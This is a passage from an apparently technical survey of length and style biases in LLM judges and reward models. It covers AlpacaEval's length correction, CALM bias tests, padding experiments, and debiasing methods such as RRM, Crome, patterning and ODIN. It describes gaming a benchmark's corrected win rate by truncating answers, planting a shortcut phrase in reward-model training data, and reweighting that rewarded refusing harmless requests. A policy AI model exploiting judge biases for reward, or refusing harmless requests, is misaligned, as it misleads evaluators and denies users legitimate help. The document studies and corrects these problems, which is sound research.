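Strength is the model's general advantage over the baseline. In the length term, d is the difference in length, s is the standard deviation of such differences, and φ is the weight of length in the verdicts on this model. The tanh function levels off, so each further increase in the length difference has less effect. The difficulty term accounts for requests on which the baseline is unusually strong or weak. After the regression is fitted, the length term is set to zero and the predicted win probabilities are averaged over all requests.

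Suppose a model has a 60% chance of winning on some request, its answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, and φ is 0.8. The log-odds of winning are ln(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.41. Length contributes 0.8 × tanh(1) = 0.61. Subtracting that leaves −0.20, so the model's chance of winning with length removed is 45%.

The correction made the ranking much harder to manipulate through the prompt. Asking a GPT-4 model for concise or detailed answers moved its win rate between 22.9% and 64.3% without the correction, but only between 41.9% and 51.6% with it. Across 38 models, the correction also raised the ranking's correlation with that of Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between the answers of two anonymous models. The rank correlation rose from 0.94 to 0.98, though with so few models the improvement falls just short of conventional statistical significance (p = 0.07).

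The corrected win rate can still be gamed in other ways. Dubois and colleagues cut most of GPT-4's answers down to a few characters, leaving intact only those that were good and about as long as the baseline's. The regression then attributed the losses to short length and predicted a high win rate at equal length. The correction raised the win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. Penalizing large values of φ brought the corrected rate down to 12.2%, still more than three times the uncorrected figure. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) reports a milder version of the problem, in which one model's corrected win rate varied between 23% and 29% depending on the requested length.

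The counterfactual question is also slightly artificial. An answer cut to the baseline's length would lose some content, whereas the regression only removes an effect of length estimated from other answers. If the model's longer answers win because they cover more, the regression removes part of that advantage too. Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that comparing models as if their answers had equal length is a simplifying assumption.

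The regression can also include other features as additional terms. Chatbot Arena's style control adds length and Markdown features to the Bradley-Terry model behind its ranking, then ranks the models by their estimated strength after accounting for those features. Because the votes come from people, this corrects for human style preferences rather than an AI judge's.

Neither method changes the judge, so a policy trained on GPT-4 Turbo's verdicts would still receive higher rewards for longer answers, regardless of the corrected ranking.

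### The CALM tests on fifteen judges

The most thorough recent test of judges is the October 2026 study by Lukassen and colleagues, which compared eight typed decision models with seven LLM judges on the same prompts. Two of the LLM judges, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, date from 2024 or earlier, and the other five are from 2026.

Most of the tests come from CALM, a benchmark of known biases in LLM judges. Each test starts with a question and two responses, one better than the other, and changes one thing that should not affect the verdict. It may add padding, an emotional tone, an invented citation, or a claim that most people prefer one response, or it may swap the order of the responses. Nine of CALM's twelve biases apply to typed decision models, and Lukassen and colleagues added three tests of their own.

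They calculate two rates. The consistency rate (CR) is the share of verdicts that stay the same when the judge gets the same prompt again. The robustness rate (RR) is the share that stay the same after the change. Subtracting them gives the excess:

excess = CR − RR

Excess is the share of verdicts that the change flips beyond those that flip by chance, and it can reverse a conclusion drawn from robustness. When the researchers added a neutral note saying that one assistant was a software engineer, Qwen3.8-27B changed 8% of its verdicts, but it changed 9% when nothing was different, so the 8% is not evidence of bias. The median typed decision model looks better than the median 2026 LLM judge in eight of eleven tests by robustness, but in only three by excess. Its advantage in robustness came mostly from repeating its own verdicts more reliably.

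The excess can understate a bias, because a chance flip sometimes undoes a flip that the change caused. Suppose chance flips 10 verdicts in 100 and the change flips 20. If the two are independent, about 2 verdicts flip twice and return to the original, so 26 differ from it. The excess is 26 − 10 = 16, not 20. Lukassen and colleagues prove that the excess never overstates the bias, provided that chance flips are as common on changed prompts as on repeated ones.

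They call a judge biased in a test only if the whole 95% interval of the excess lies above 5 in 100. A plain significance test would have been too easy to pass. For typed decision models it flagged 81 of 88 combinations of model and test, of which only 43 exceeded the margin. (One test works the other way round. It breaks the reasoning of the better response, so the judge should change its verdict, and the excess counts the verdicts that wrongly stay.)

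The table gives the number of biased judges in each test:

| Change | Typed decision models (of 8) | LLM judges of 2026 (of 5) | Older LLM judges (of 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional tone on either response | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| Invented citation on the better response | 7 | 5 | 1 |
| Invented citation on the worse response | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| Padding on the better response | 3 | 5 | 0 |
| Padding on the worse response | 1 | 0 | 1 |
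| Responses swapped | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| Claimed majority for the worse response | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Famous model's name on the worse response | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Broken reasoning in the better response | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Irrelevant note about food | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Note on an assistant's identity | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Neutral note | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Biases towards position, popularity and famous names have largely disappeared in the 2026 LLM judges but persist in typed decision models. The 2026 LLM judges are still biased by how a response is written. Emotional tone had the strongest effect on both kinds of judge. When GPT-4 Turbo rewrote the better response in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone, the median 2026 LLM judge's accuracy fell from 97% to 30%, and the median typed decision model's fell from 99% to 42%.

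### Padding on the worse and on the better response

The two padding tests use 500 questions in mathematics and science. GPT-4 Turbo expanded one response in each pair with relevant but redundant sentences, following an instruction to add no new information. CALM itself pads only the worse response. That can reveal a judge that rewards padding, but one that penalizes padding will keep choosing the better response and appear robust. Lukassen and colleagues therefore padded the better response as well. The table gives accuracy in percent and the excess in verdicts per 100, with biases in bold:

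| Judge | Accuracy, no padding | Accuracy, worse padded | Accuracy, better padded | Excess, worse padded | Excess, better padded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 86 | 72 | 95 | **16** | 7 |
| GPT-4o | 99 | 97 | 95 | 2 | 4 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 94 | 98 | 75 | 3 | **19** |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 98 | 99 | 81 | 1 | **17** |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 97 | 98 | 85 | 1 | **14** |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 96 | 97 | 85 | 1 | **13** |
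| Qwen3.8-27B | 97 | 98 | 87 | 0 | **10** |
| D1 | 99 | 100 | 85 | 1 | **14** |
| Jev 1.13 | 100 | 100 | 90 | 0 | **9** |
| Kev 4B | 99 | 99 | 90 | 0 | **9** |
| Clef | 99 | 99 | 93 | 1 | 6 |
| Clef Flash | 92 | 86 | 97 | **10** | 6 |
| Tev1 4B | 99 | 99 | 95 | 1 | 3 |
| Solar Decide | 96 | 93 | 95 | 6 | 3 |
| Perplexity Decider | 99 | 99 | 98 | 1 | 2 |

All five LLM judges of 2026 would have passed if they had been given only CALM's original test. But when the better response is padded, all five are biased against it, even though the prompt told them "Do not allow the length of the responses to influence your evaluation."

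Padding the better response instead of the worse one raises GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy by 23 points and lowers GPT-6.1 Sol's by the same amount. If being free of length bias means that padding makes no difference, the newer judge is no closer to it than the older one.

Counting flipped verdicts also misses part of the effect. Padding the better response flipped about 9% of Jev's verdicts, but lowered its probability for that response by 0.16 on average. A typical typed decision model's probabilities move by only about 0.003 when it gets the same prompt again. If a developer used Jev's probabilities as a training reward, the reward would include the whole shift, even when the verdict stayed the same.

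### The objection that padding makes a response worse

Padding wastes the reader's time, so perhaps a judge should penalize it. This objection is strong here because the two responses in each pair are equally correct and complete. CALM uses GPT-4 Turbo to make the worse response less clear and less coherent, but repetition also reduces clarity. Padding the better response could therefore make it the less clear of the two, and the judge would then be right to change its verdict.

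One question in the set asks for the price of a pen. Padding lengthens the better answer from 41 words to 79, adding phrases such as "interestingly enough" and "quite simply" and stating the result twice. The worse answer reaches its result with "boom, you got the mag price" and ends with "dude". Most readers would probably still choose the padded answer, but this is a guess because Lukassen and colleagues did not collect human verdicts on these pairs.

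The instruction to ignore length only partly answers the objection. A judge following it shouldn't count words, but could still penalize redundancy or lost clarity. The same prompt includes helpfulness and relevance among its criteria, and a judge could reasonably mark padding down under either.

The judges also tend to change their verdicts on the same pairs. After the better response was padded, a 2026 LLM judge changed its verdict in 46% of cases where another had done so, compared with 10% where the other had kept its verdict. GPT-4 Turbo may have spoiled some of the responses and left others fairly readable, or the judges may share a tendency to penalize padding, which changes the verdict on the closest pairs. The emotional rewrites raise the same problem, and Lukassen and colleagues say that only human judgments of the same items could separate such explanations there.

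The test shows that newer LLM judges react to padding in the opposite direction from GPT-3.5 Turbo, and strongly enough that padding sometimes outweighs a difference in quality they otherwise detect almost every time. Whether this happens too often depends on how often people would make the same choice. Having annotators judge the padded pairs and computing the miscalibration rate would answer that. If people also switched to the other response in 10 to 19 pairs out of 100, and in the same pairs, the judges would have no bias to correct.

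A judge that penalizes padding also doesn't necessarily penalize length. Every longer version in this test is redundant, so a judge could mark those versions down and still reward answers that are long because they cover more.

### Diffusion judges

All the LLM judges covered so far are autoregressive, which means they read and write text from left to right. Diffusion language models can instead interpret each word using the words both before and after it, which might make them less sensitive to the order and length of responses. *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (Casu, Battiato and Cavallaro, November 2026) tested this by matching three diffusion judges with three autoregressive ones of similar ability and running the nine CALM tests on all six.

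The diffusion judges were on average 4.7 points more robust than the autoregressive judges, but most of that lead came from one pair, in which the autoregressive judge was Claude Haiku 4.5. Without that judge, the lead was 0.8 points, with a 95% interval from −0.1 to 1.7. In the pair that shares an architecture, robustness was 87.9% for DiffusionGemma and 87.7% for Gemma 4 26B.

Even the larger figure is mostly due to consistency. The diffusion judges also repeated their verdicts more often, by 4.9 points, so subtracting robustness from consistency, as Lukassen and colleagues do, leaves an average gap of about 7 points for both kinds of judge. Casu and colleagues' test also could not have detected a judge that penalizes padding, because they used CALM's released data, in which only the worse response is padded.

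## Training data that separates content from style

Judges learn shortcuts from their training pairs, so many fixes start there. In the earlier Skywork example, structure got a weight of 0.64 because the structured response won 65.5% of the pairs where only one response had structure. If structured responses won as often as they lost, the weight would be zero. Developers can bring it to zero by adding pairs or by changing how much each existing pair counts. The table shows how several changes would affect 100 pairs with only one structured response, counting a tie as half a win for each side.

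| Change | Win rate of structure | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65.5% | 0.64 |
| Add 100 ties | 57.8% | 0.31 |
| Add 900 ties | 51.6% | 0.06 |
| Add 31 pairs in which structure loses | 50.0% | 0 |
| Add 100 pairs in which structure loses | 32.8% | −0.72 |
| Count each win of structure as 0.53 of a pair | 50.0% | 0 |

Ties shrink the weight on structure towards zero but never below it, however many developers add. Pairs in which structure always loses reduce the weight much faster, but too many make it negative, so the judge marks structured responses down. A real reward model also detects some content, and that content explains part of the labels, so its weights would move less than these.

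Balancing the existing data takes less work than the other options, but it has given mixed results. When Singhal and colleagues balanced their preference data by length, the correlation between score and length fell on the technical questions, and the resulting policy wrote shorter answers than the starting model and still did better in comparisons. On the synthetic dialogues, the correlation stayed strong. Balancing can also reduce accuracy. Lamparth and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Bu and colleagues in which length balancing more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators favor the longer response.

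### RRM: responses taken from other prompts

A list looks the same whatever the prompt, whereas a good answer is good only for its own prompt. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RRM*, use this difference to separate the two without writing any new text. (RRM stands for robust reward model.) They shuffle the dataset twice, so that each prompt comes with its own two responses and four responses from two other prompts. Six responses make 15 pairs. One is the original, and simple rules label the other 14:

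- If only one response belongs to the prompt, it wins, even if annotators originally rejected it. This covers eight pairs.
- If neither response belongs to the prompt, the pair is a tie. This covers six pairs.

For example, suppose the prompt asks why the sky is blue:

| Response A | Response B | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Two plain sentences about scattered light | A camping checklist with headings and bullet points | A wins |
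| A camping checklist with headings and bullet points | One plain sentence about boiling water | Tie |

In the eight pairs with a winner, half of the winning responses and half of the losing responses were originally chosen, and the rest were originally rejected. Any style that annotators liked is therefore equally common among winners and losers. If structure separates the two responses equally often in all 15 pairs, its win rate falls from 65.5% to 51.0%, and its weight falls from 0.64 to 0.04.

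Many of the new pairs are too easy to teach a reward model anything because one response is obviously off topic, such as a camping checklist given in response to a prompt about the sky. Liu, Xiong and colleagues first trained an ordinary reward model on 700,000 pairs and ran it on half of the new ones. They kept a pair only if the model's predicted probability was at least 0.2 away from the correct value (1, 0 or, for a tie, 0.5). Roughly a third of the pairs they checked survived, leaving 2.4 million pairs in total. The chosen response was the longer one about 60% of the time in the original data, but the lengths were much more even in the new data.

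The new reward model scored 84.2% on RewardBench, a standard test of how often a judge picks the better of two responses, against 80.6% for the ordinary one. Its accuracy on reasoning was lower (90.6% against 94.6%), which the researchers attribute to style mattering less in mathematics and code. In a best-of-N test with 64 drafts per prompt, the new model's picks averaged 1,770 characters and the ordinary model's 2,992. The shorter picks still won more often on AlpacaEval (63.0% against 57.6%), even before any correction for length. Because AlpacaEval's judge tends to favor longer answers, the shorter picks probably had better content.

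Liu, Xiong and colleagues also planted a shortcut in the training data by adding "Sure, here is the response:" to the start of 10% of the chosen responses. They trained both kinds of reward model on this data. When some drafts in a best-of-N batch began with the same phrase, the new model picked those drafts less often than the ordinary one did.

The ties contributed little. A policy trained with preferences from the full method had a length-controlled win rate of 52.5%, and leaving out the ties lowered it only to 51.7%. Most of the benefit came from pairs in which an on-topic response beats an off-topic one.

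A weakness of the method is that no added pair compares two on-topic responses, which is the comparison a judge has to make in practice. A reward model could fit all the new labels by ignoring style in off-topic responses while still rewarding it in on-topic ones. The shorter best-of-N picks suggest this mostly didn't happen with length.

### Crome: better versions, worse versions and unrelated questions

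RRM teaches a reward model to value relevance, but relevance is only a small part of quality. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) adds training pairs that differ in other real qualities. Its method, Crome, has four steps.

1. A language model lists the attributes that matter for a good answer, such as factual accuracy or clarity.
2. It rewrites an existing response to make one attribute better or worse, changing as little else as possible. The better version wins.
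3. The method places pairs of responses, both original and rewritten, under an unrelated question and labels them as ties.
4. A reward model trained on the original data scores the new pairs, and only those on which it is wrong or uncertain stay in the training set.

For example, one answer to "How do vaccines work?" correctly explains that a vaccine trains the immune system, while a degraded version says that the vaccine itself kills the virus. The original wins because it is correct. As answers to "How do I make pancakes?", the same two texts tie because both are useless.

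For ordinary pairs, training uses the Bradley-Terry loss. For ties it uses

loss = −½ · [ln sigmoid(d) + ln sigmoid(−d)]

where d is the difference between the two scores. The loss is smallest at d = 0 and grows in both directions, so a tie also corrects a reward model that dislikes a feature.

The ties also let Crome work without a list of spurious features. A rewrite that makes an answer clearer may also make it longer, add a heading or change its tone. When the two versions appear under the pancake question, clarity no longer matters, but the other differences remain. The tie label trains the reward model to ignore those differences, even if nobody has identified them. Ties between original responses do the same for styles that vary naturally in the data.

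Srivastava and colleagues also prove, for an idealized model, that the error in the learned reward grows only with the logarithm of the number of spurious features. But the proof assumes that changing a real attribute never changes a spurious one, so it excludes cases where making an answer clearer also makes it longer. The ties are meant to handle those cases, so the theorem supports the rewritten pairs better than the whole method.

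Crome reached 87.8% on RewardBench, compared with 82.5% for RRM and 81.2% for ordinary training, when all three used Gemma 2 9B as the base model and a judge that compares both responses directly. Most of Crome's lead over RRM came from safety and reasoning. RRM scored higher than Crome on the hardest chat pairs in three of the six combinations of base model and judge type, so Crome's higher average may come more from detecting errors better than from relying less on style.

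The reWordBench benchmark provides more direct evidence. It changes prompts and responses without changing their meaning, for instance by paraphrasing them or adding irrelevant text. Crome was more accurate than the other methods on 21 of 23 kinds of change, even though Srivastava and colleagues never trained it on these changes specifically. But the benchmark covers much more than length and formatting, and they don't report the gap between easy and hard accuracy on RM-Bench.

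Researchers also compared three ways of making ties, all of which did better than training without ties. The first is to paraphrase a response, but this can accidentally change the content and make the label wrong. The second is to rewrite the rejected response so that its content matches the chosen one while keeping its own style. The third is to pair the responses with an unrelated question, which requires no rewriting. Unrelated questions gave the best results on RewardBench, while content-matched ties did best on reWordBench.

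A theoretical analysis by Moya and colleagues (2026) supports the general approach. According to *Selective Tie Learning* (2026), the analysis finds that a model relies on a spurious feature because the feature is more common in chosen responses or because it correlates with real quality. Balancing the data only by length doesn't remove the second cause, which may partly explain why balancing failed on the synthetic dialogues. Moya and colleagues show that training on ties reduces this reliance overall. *Selective Tie Learning* adds a way to choose the most useful ties from a fixed pool when the training budget is limited, by estimating how much each tie would change the reliance.

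### Pairs in which the feature always loses

A developer who knows which feature a judge overrates can target it directly. Bharadwaj and colleagues did this for length, structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. They first tested pairs of responses that differed mainly in one of these features. The reward model tended to prefer the response with more of the feature (an average correlation of +0.36), while people had a slight preference for the one with less (−0.12).

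To build the new training data, they took Skywork pairs in which neither response had the feature and used GPT-4o to add it to the rejected response. The original chosen response remained the winner. For jargon, a plain explanation of how exercise helps the heart might beat a weaker answer that now says exercise "facilitates hemodynamic homeostasis". They mixed in ordinary pairs from Chatbot Arena to keep the data from becoming too unusual, then fine-tuned existing reward models on the combined set.

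Average miscalibration, the share of pairs on which the judge and the majority of annotators disagree, fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. Miscalibration fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length, but rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. RewardBench scores hardly changed.

Bharadwaj and colleagues explain the two increases as overcorrection. Before fine-tuning, the reward models chose structured responses about as often as people did, and sycophantic ones less often. The models had no excess preference to remove, yet every new pair still labeled the response with the feature as the worse one. With 100 annotated pairs per feature, the increases amount to only four or five pairs, so their exact size is uncertain, but increases are what we would expect from this training. Comparing the judge's skew with people's before adding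 any data would have shown that these two features didn't need correcting. Fine-tuning on several features at once improved results for length, jargon and vagueness.

*RewardExplainer* (2026) first searches for the features that a particular reward model overrates, then uses GPT-4o to add each one to rejected responses from 500 Skywork pairs. A language model checks that the chosen response is still better and that only the rejected one has the feature. This left between 528 and 811 pairs for each of three reward models. The check prevents wrong labels, but it doesn't prevent overcorrection, because the feature appears only in rejected responses.

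### JudgeBiasBench and training against twelve biases

*Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to twelve biases and to LLM judges as well as reward models. In its benchmark, JudgeBiasBench, seven of the biases concern features of the response itself, including length, attractive formatting and confident tone. The other five concern the order of the responses, claims about what most people prefer, a phrase that makes the second response look like a correction of the first, cues about gender, and cues about race.

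The benchmark starts from response pairs with human labels and adds one bias to each pair. For most biases, Gemini 2.5 Pro then checks that the better response is still better. The main measure is the bias sensitivity rate, the share of originally correct verdicts that become wrong after the change. For LLM judges, this rate also includes verdicts that would have flipped by chance. Lukassen and colleagues subtract these chance flips in their tests.

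To train judges, Zhou and colleagues use a different dataset and have GPT-4o write new rejected responses. These look polished and show the target feature strongly, but contain subtle errors. In the paper's running example, the correct response states that 0.9 is greater than 0.11. The incorrect one has the heading "Analysis Summary" and puts the false claim in bold. The error gives the judge a factual reason to reject the response, which a rewrite that only adds jargon would not.

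Reward models learn to pick the chosen response out of a group that contains the original rejected response and n new ones:

loss = −ln [ e^(s⁺/τ) / (e^(s⁺/τ) + e^(s⁻/τ) + Σ e^(sᵢ/τ)) ]

Here s⁺ is the score of the chosen response, s⁻ is the score of the original rejected response, and each sᵢ is the score of a new response. The parameter τ controls how sharply the loss reacts to score differences. With no new responses and τ = 1, this is the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss. LLM judges are first trained to imitate a small set of examples of GPT-4o reasoning about biased pairs. They are then trained with reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for a correct verdict and a penalty of 0.5 for an answer in the wrong format.

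The table shows accuracy before and after the benchmark adds a bias, and the sensitivity rate, all in percent:

| Judge | Training pairs | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, bias added | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM judge, Qwen2.5 7B | Ordinary | 73.1 | 64.9 | 20.7 |
| | With biased responses | 72.1 | 77.4 | 10.8 |
| Reward model, Qwen2.5 7B | Ordinary | 77.0 | 56.9 | 33.3 |
| | With biased responses | 75.5 | 80.5 | 12.2 |
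| Reward model, Llama 3.1 8B | Ordinary | 79.8 | 60.0 | 31.2 |
| | With biased responses | 77.2 | 83.7 | 9.3 |

Sensitivity falls by almost half for the LLM judge and by more than 60% for the reward models. But all three newly trained judges are 5.0 to 6.5 points more accurate when a bias is present than when it is absent. A judge that ignored the added features would score about the same on both. These judges may have overcorrected, learning to treat confident tone or attractive formatting as a sign of a wrong answer. Or adding the bias may have made some of the worse responses even worse, and training may have helped the judges detect this. In the benchmark's examples, the wrong answer has the extra length and bold type. Adding them to the right answer, as Lukassen and colleagues did with padding, would help show which explanation is right.

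Adding more biased pairs to the training data eventually stops helping. The LLM judge had a sensitivity of 10.8% and a RewardBench score of 79.7% when trained on one biased pair for every four ordinary ones. With equal numbers of each, its sensitivity rose to 11.9% and its RewardBench score fell to 75.2%.

### Patterning: reweighting pairs by their measured effect

All of these methods except balancing add data. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) instead reweights the existing pairs. It estimates how each training pair affects the reward model's accuracy on RM-Bench, gives more weight to pairs that raise accuracy and less to pairs that lower it, and retrains the model from the start.

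To estimate the effects, they take a trained reward model and sample many slightly altered copies of it that still fit the training data well. For each copy, they record the loss on every training pair and on RM-Bench's easy, normal and hard comparisons. If copies with a low loss on some pair also tend to have a low loss on the hard comparisons, giving that pair more weight should improve hard accuracy. The formal measure is the pair's susceptibility, a term from physics:

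susceptibility = −Cov(loss on the RM-Bench split, loss on the pair − average training loss)

A negative value means that more weight on the pair should lower the loss on that split. With three splits and 74,508 Skywork pairs, the susceptibilities form a matrix χ with three rows and 74,508 columns. The researchers then specify the change they want. Their main target is (2, −1, −2), which asks for a higher loss on easy comparisons, a slightly lower one on normal comparisons and a lower one on hard comparisons. The weights are

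weight of pair j = 1 + α · (χ⁺ · target)ⱼ

where χ⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of the matrix, which finds the smallest overall change in the weights expected to produce the target, and α sets its strength. About 5% of the weights come out negative. For those pairs, the researchers swap the chosen and rejected responses and use the weight without its minus sign.

One Skywork pair is an example of the kind of data that is given more weight on average. The prompt is a request for a way to reduce water pollution. The chosen response is a single sentence about disposing of hazardous materials properly, and the rejected one is a long, formatted list about air pollution. Length and formatting favor the wrong response here, so a reward model has to rely on the content to choose correctly.

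The weights correlate more strongly with length (−0.23) than with any other surface feature, so Wang and colleagues also tried a version that used length alone. They gave a pair less weight the longer its chosen response was relative to the rejected one. These results are from one run with Gemma 2 9B. Scores are in percent, and the gap between easy and hard is in percentage points. RewardBench 2 is the harder successor to RewardBench.

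| Weights | Easy | Normal | Hard | Gap | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All equal | 87.6 | 70.0 | 42.0 | 45.6 | 74.0 |
| Patterning | 74.0 | 68.7 | 54.3 | 19.7 | 72.5 |
| Length only | 46.3 | 66.7 | 72.0 | −25.7 | 64.6 |

Averaged over five runs, patterning raised hard accuracy from 42.4% to 56.6% and lowered easy accuracy from 87.6% to 73.6%.

The length-only version has the best hard accuracy only because it has switched from favoring richer style to favoring plainer style. It gets most comparisons wrong when the right answer has the richer style, and its normal accuracy has fallen, so it has not become better at judging content.

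This happened because the length-only rule makes many good long answers enter training as losers. A pair gets a weight of about −1.5 when the chosen response's length advantage is one standard deviation above average. The negative sign swaps the labels, so the reward model learns that the shorter response won, and the pair counts one and a half times. Swapping begins at 0.4 standard deviations above average, though pairs more than one standard deviation from the average keep a weight of 1. Wang and colleagues note that they did not tune this version and that a gentler one might work better. The result is as much a warning about correcting too strongly as about using length.

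As a judge relies less on style, its easy accuracy should fall towards its normal accuracy, so the drop in easy accuracy under patterning is not a failure in itself. Patterning brought the two within about five points of each other but didn't improve normal accuracy, so its success is limited to narrowing the gap.

### Overcorrection hidden in an average

Even the better result contains a serious overcorrection, which is visible only when the benchmark's categories are separate. These figures are averages over five runs:

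| Category | Gap before | Gap after | Normal before | Normal after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 60.6 | −0.4 | 73.2 | 74.3 |
| Code | 43.9 | 43.8 | 52.2 | 52.9 |
| Mathematics | 67.3 | 42.1 | 60.6 | 58.4 |
| Harmful requests | 2.2 | −7.0 | 98.6 | 99.4 |
| Harmless requests that sound harmful | 21.4 | −36.9 | 92.2 | 75.4 |

In chat, the gap disappears and normal accuracy rises slightly, which is close to ideal. Results on code don't change. For harmless requests that sound harmful, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game, the judge now strongly favors the plainer style and makes many more mistakes even when the styles match.

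Wang and colleagues traced most of this damage to 2,112 training pairs in which the rejected response is a refusal and the chosen one is more than twice as long. In one pair, the user asks for a scene in which two characters quietly put out a campfire, and the chosen response writes it while the rejected one refuses. The chosen response is longer because it does what the user asked, but patterning gave these pairs an average weight of only 0.27 and swapped the labels of 27% of them. In effect, this taught the reward model that refusing harmless requests was often better.

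Length explains only part of this, since other pairs with an equally lopsided length ratio had an average weight of 0.56. When the researchers reset the weights of the 2,112 pairs to 1 and retrained, easy accuracy on these requests rose from 52.2% to 83.0%, compared with 96.3% before patterning. Hard accuracy over the whole benchmark stayed at 57.0%, so the harmful reweighting had not contributed to the repair.

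They also tried separate targets for each category and split, 15 in all. This kept easy accuracy on harmless requests almost unchanged and raised overall hard accuracy by 10.2 points. But it left a gap of 46.5 points in chat and lowered RewardBench 2 accuracy by 4.3 points, compared with 1.4 points for the simpler target. It also swapped the labels of 18% of all training pairs.

Patterning works without anyone naming the spurious feature, but it requires a benchmark that varies that feature, and any gap in the benchmark carries over into the weights. RM-Bench varies length and formatting together. In pairs of similar length, the weights were almost unrelated to lists and headings, so the method was mainly correcting for length. The researchers also used RM-Bench both to set the target and to measure success, and they consulted RewardBench 2 when choosing their settings, so neither benchmark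 is a fully independent test.

Estimating the susceptibilities took about 2,000 hours on B200 chips, but related models can reuse the weights. Weights computed on the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 raised hard accuracy by 16.0 points on the 2-billion version and 13.6 on the 27-billion version, but by only 2.8 points on Llama 3.1 8B.

### Much more data

Wang and colleagues also list results for Skywork-Reward-V2, a series of reward models trained on 26 million preference pairs that people and language models selected from a pool of 40 million. The version based on Llama 3.1 8B scores 97.0% on easy comparisons, 95.0% on normal ones and 86.5% on hard ones.

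This is a different kind of improvement from patterning's. The gap is 10.5 points, against 42.4 for the 2024 Skywork model with the same base, and normal accuracy is 20 points higher. The newer model is apparently much better at recognizing right answers, so style has less influence on its verdicts. Still, on JudgeBiasBench, its originally correct verdicts became wrong in 15.5% of cases in the length test and 20.4% in the attractive-formatting test.

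## Reward models trained to keep length and quality apart

Better training pairs reduce a reward model's reliance on length but don't always remove it, because length helps predict the labels in most datasets. Some methods keep the same pairs and change the reward model instead, usually by adding a second output or a term to the loss. The aim is a quality score that carries no information about the response's length.

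### Zero correlation, independence and invariance

"No information" can mean several things. The weakest is zero correlation, which only rules out a straight-line trend. Suppose a reward model gives three equally good responses these scores:

| Words | Score |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 |
| 200 | 3 |
| 300 | 1 |

The correlation between length and score is exactly zero because the score's rise from 100 to 200 words cancels its fall from 200 to 300. Yet length completely determines the score, and a policy trained on that score would learn to write 200 words for every question.

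A stronger condition is that the average score is the same at every length. That rules out the curve above but still allows the spread of scores to differ. Suppose short responses always score 1, while half of the long ones score 2 and the other half 0. Both groups average 1, but if half of a policy's drafts are long, best-of-8 sampling picks a long one about 90% of the time. Full independence means the whole distribution of scores is the same at every length.

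Making scores independent of length is different from making them invariant to length, meaning that a response keeps its score when only its length changes. A judge that counts correct facts and ignores padding is invariant, but training it for independence would make it less accurate wherever longer responses contain more facts.

### ODIN's two heads

The method in *ODIN*, from 2024, aims for zero correlation. It gives the reward model two heads that read the same internal representation, one returning a quality score Q and the other a length score L. The ranking loss is the usual Bradley-Terry loss applied to their sum:

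ranking loss = −average of ln sigmoid([Q + L](chosen) − [Q + L](rejected))

A second loss sends the length signal to the right head:

length loss = |corr(Q, length)| − corr(L, length)

This loss reaches its minimum of −1 when Q has no correlation with length and L correlates perfectly with it. A third loss, |W_Q · W_L|, pushes the two heads' weight vectors to be perpendicular, so that they use different directions of the representation. The model could trivially lower both losses by setting all of Q's weights to zero, so the researchers normalize the weights.

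The ranking loss uses the sum of the quality score Q and the length score L because the labels partly follow length. In ODIN's test data, annotators chose the longer response in 66% of pairs. Scoring every longer response ln(0.66 / 0.34) ≈ 0.66 higher would reproduce that rate regardless of content. The length head can supply this difference, so the quality head doesn't have to. Once the reward model is trained, ODIN discards the length head and trains the policy on Q alone, because the policy could otherwise earn reward through L by writing more.

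ODIN was trained on 22,065 pairs from OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations that people wrote and rated, using the 7-billion-parameter model Vicuna. On test data, its quality score had a correlation of −0.03 with length. The rank correlation, which also picks up trends that rise unevenly, was 0.01, compared with 0.42 for an ordinary reward model. ODIN's accuracy was only slightly lower, at 69.2% compared with 70.1%.

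The researchers compared the resulting policies at similar average lengths because GPT-4, the judge, may itself favor longer responses. At average lengths of 210 tokens or more, ODIN's policies beat those trained with the ordinary reward model, even though the latter had length penalties and more tuning. Eight students who compared length-matched responses also preferred ODIN's. Scores on knowledge and reasoning benchmarks hardly changed.

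ODIN agreed with annotators in 82.4% of pairs where they chose the longer response, but only 45.4% where they chose the shorter one. The ordinary model's figures were 86.8% and 39.3%. Since annotators chose the longer response in 66% of pairs, ODIN's quality score must have picked the longer response in roughly 73% of pairs, compared with about 78% for the ordinary model.

A score with no correlation can still favor length this often, because the length loss pools responses to different prompts. As with the pooled correlations discussed earlier, the general level of scores for each prompt gets in the way. Here is an invented example:

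| Prompt | Words in two responses | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| A question with a short answer | 50, 150 | 1, 2 |
| A request for an essay | 450, 550 | 0.75, 1.75 |

The longer response scores one point higher both times, but the correlation between length and score over all four responses is zero. A reward model can therefore reduce the length loss by lowering every score on prompts that attract long responses, without changing which response it prefers on any prompt. The paper doesn't test whether ODIN did this, but the split accuracies would be consistent with it.

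The loss also targets only length, so the quality head can still reward headings or a confident tone. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on mitigating such biases and found that none provided the evidence needed to certify success.

### The earlier product of experts

Shen and colleagues had tried a looser version of the idea in 2023. They trained two separate reward models together, a 7-billion-parameter "main expert" and a 560-million-parameter "bias-only expert", and applied the ranking loss to a combined score:

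combined score ∝ main score × bias-only score

This is why they called the method a product of experts. As with ODIN, only the main expert goes on to train the policy.

Their method makes the second expert bad at everything except simple patterns, and it never measures length. The expert is small and has a higher learning rate, which tends to produce coarse rules. The researchers also add random noise to its input, so that the meaning of the text is hard to recover but its length stays obvious.

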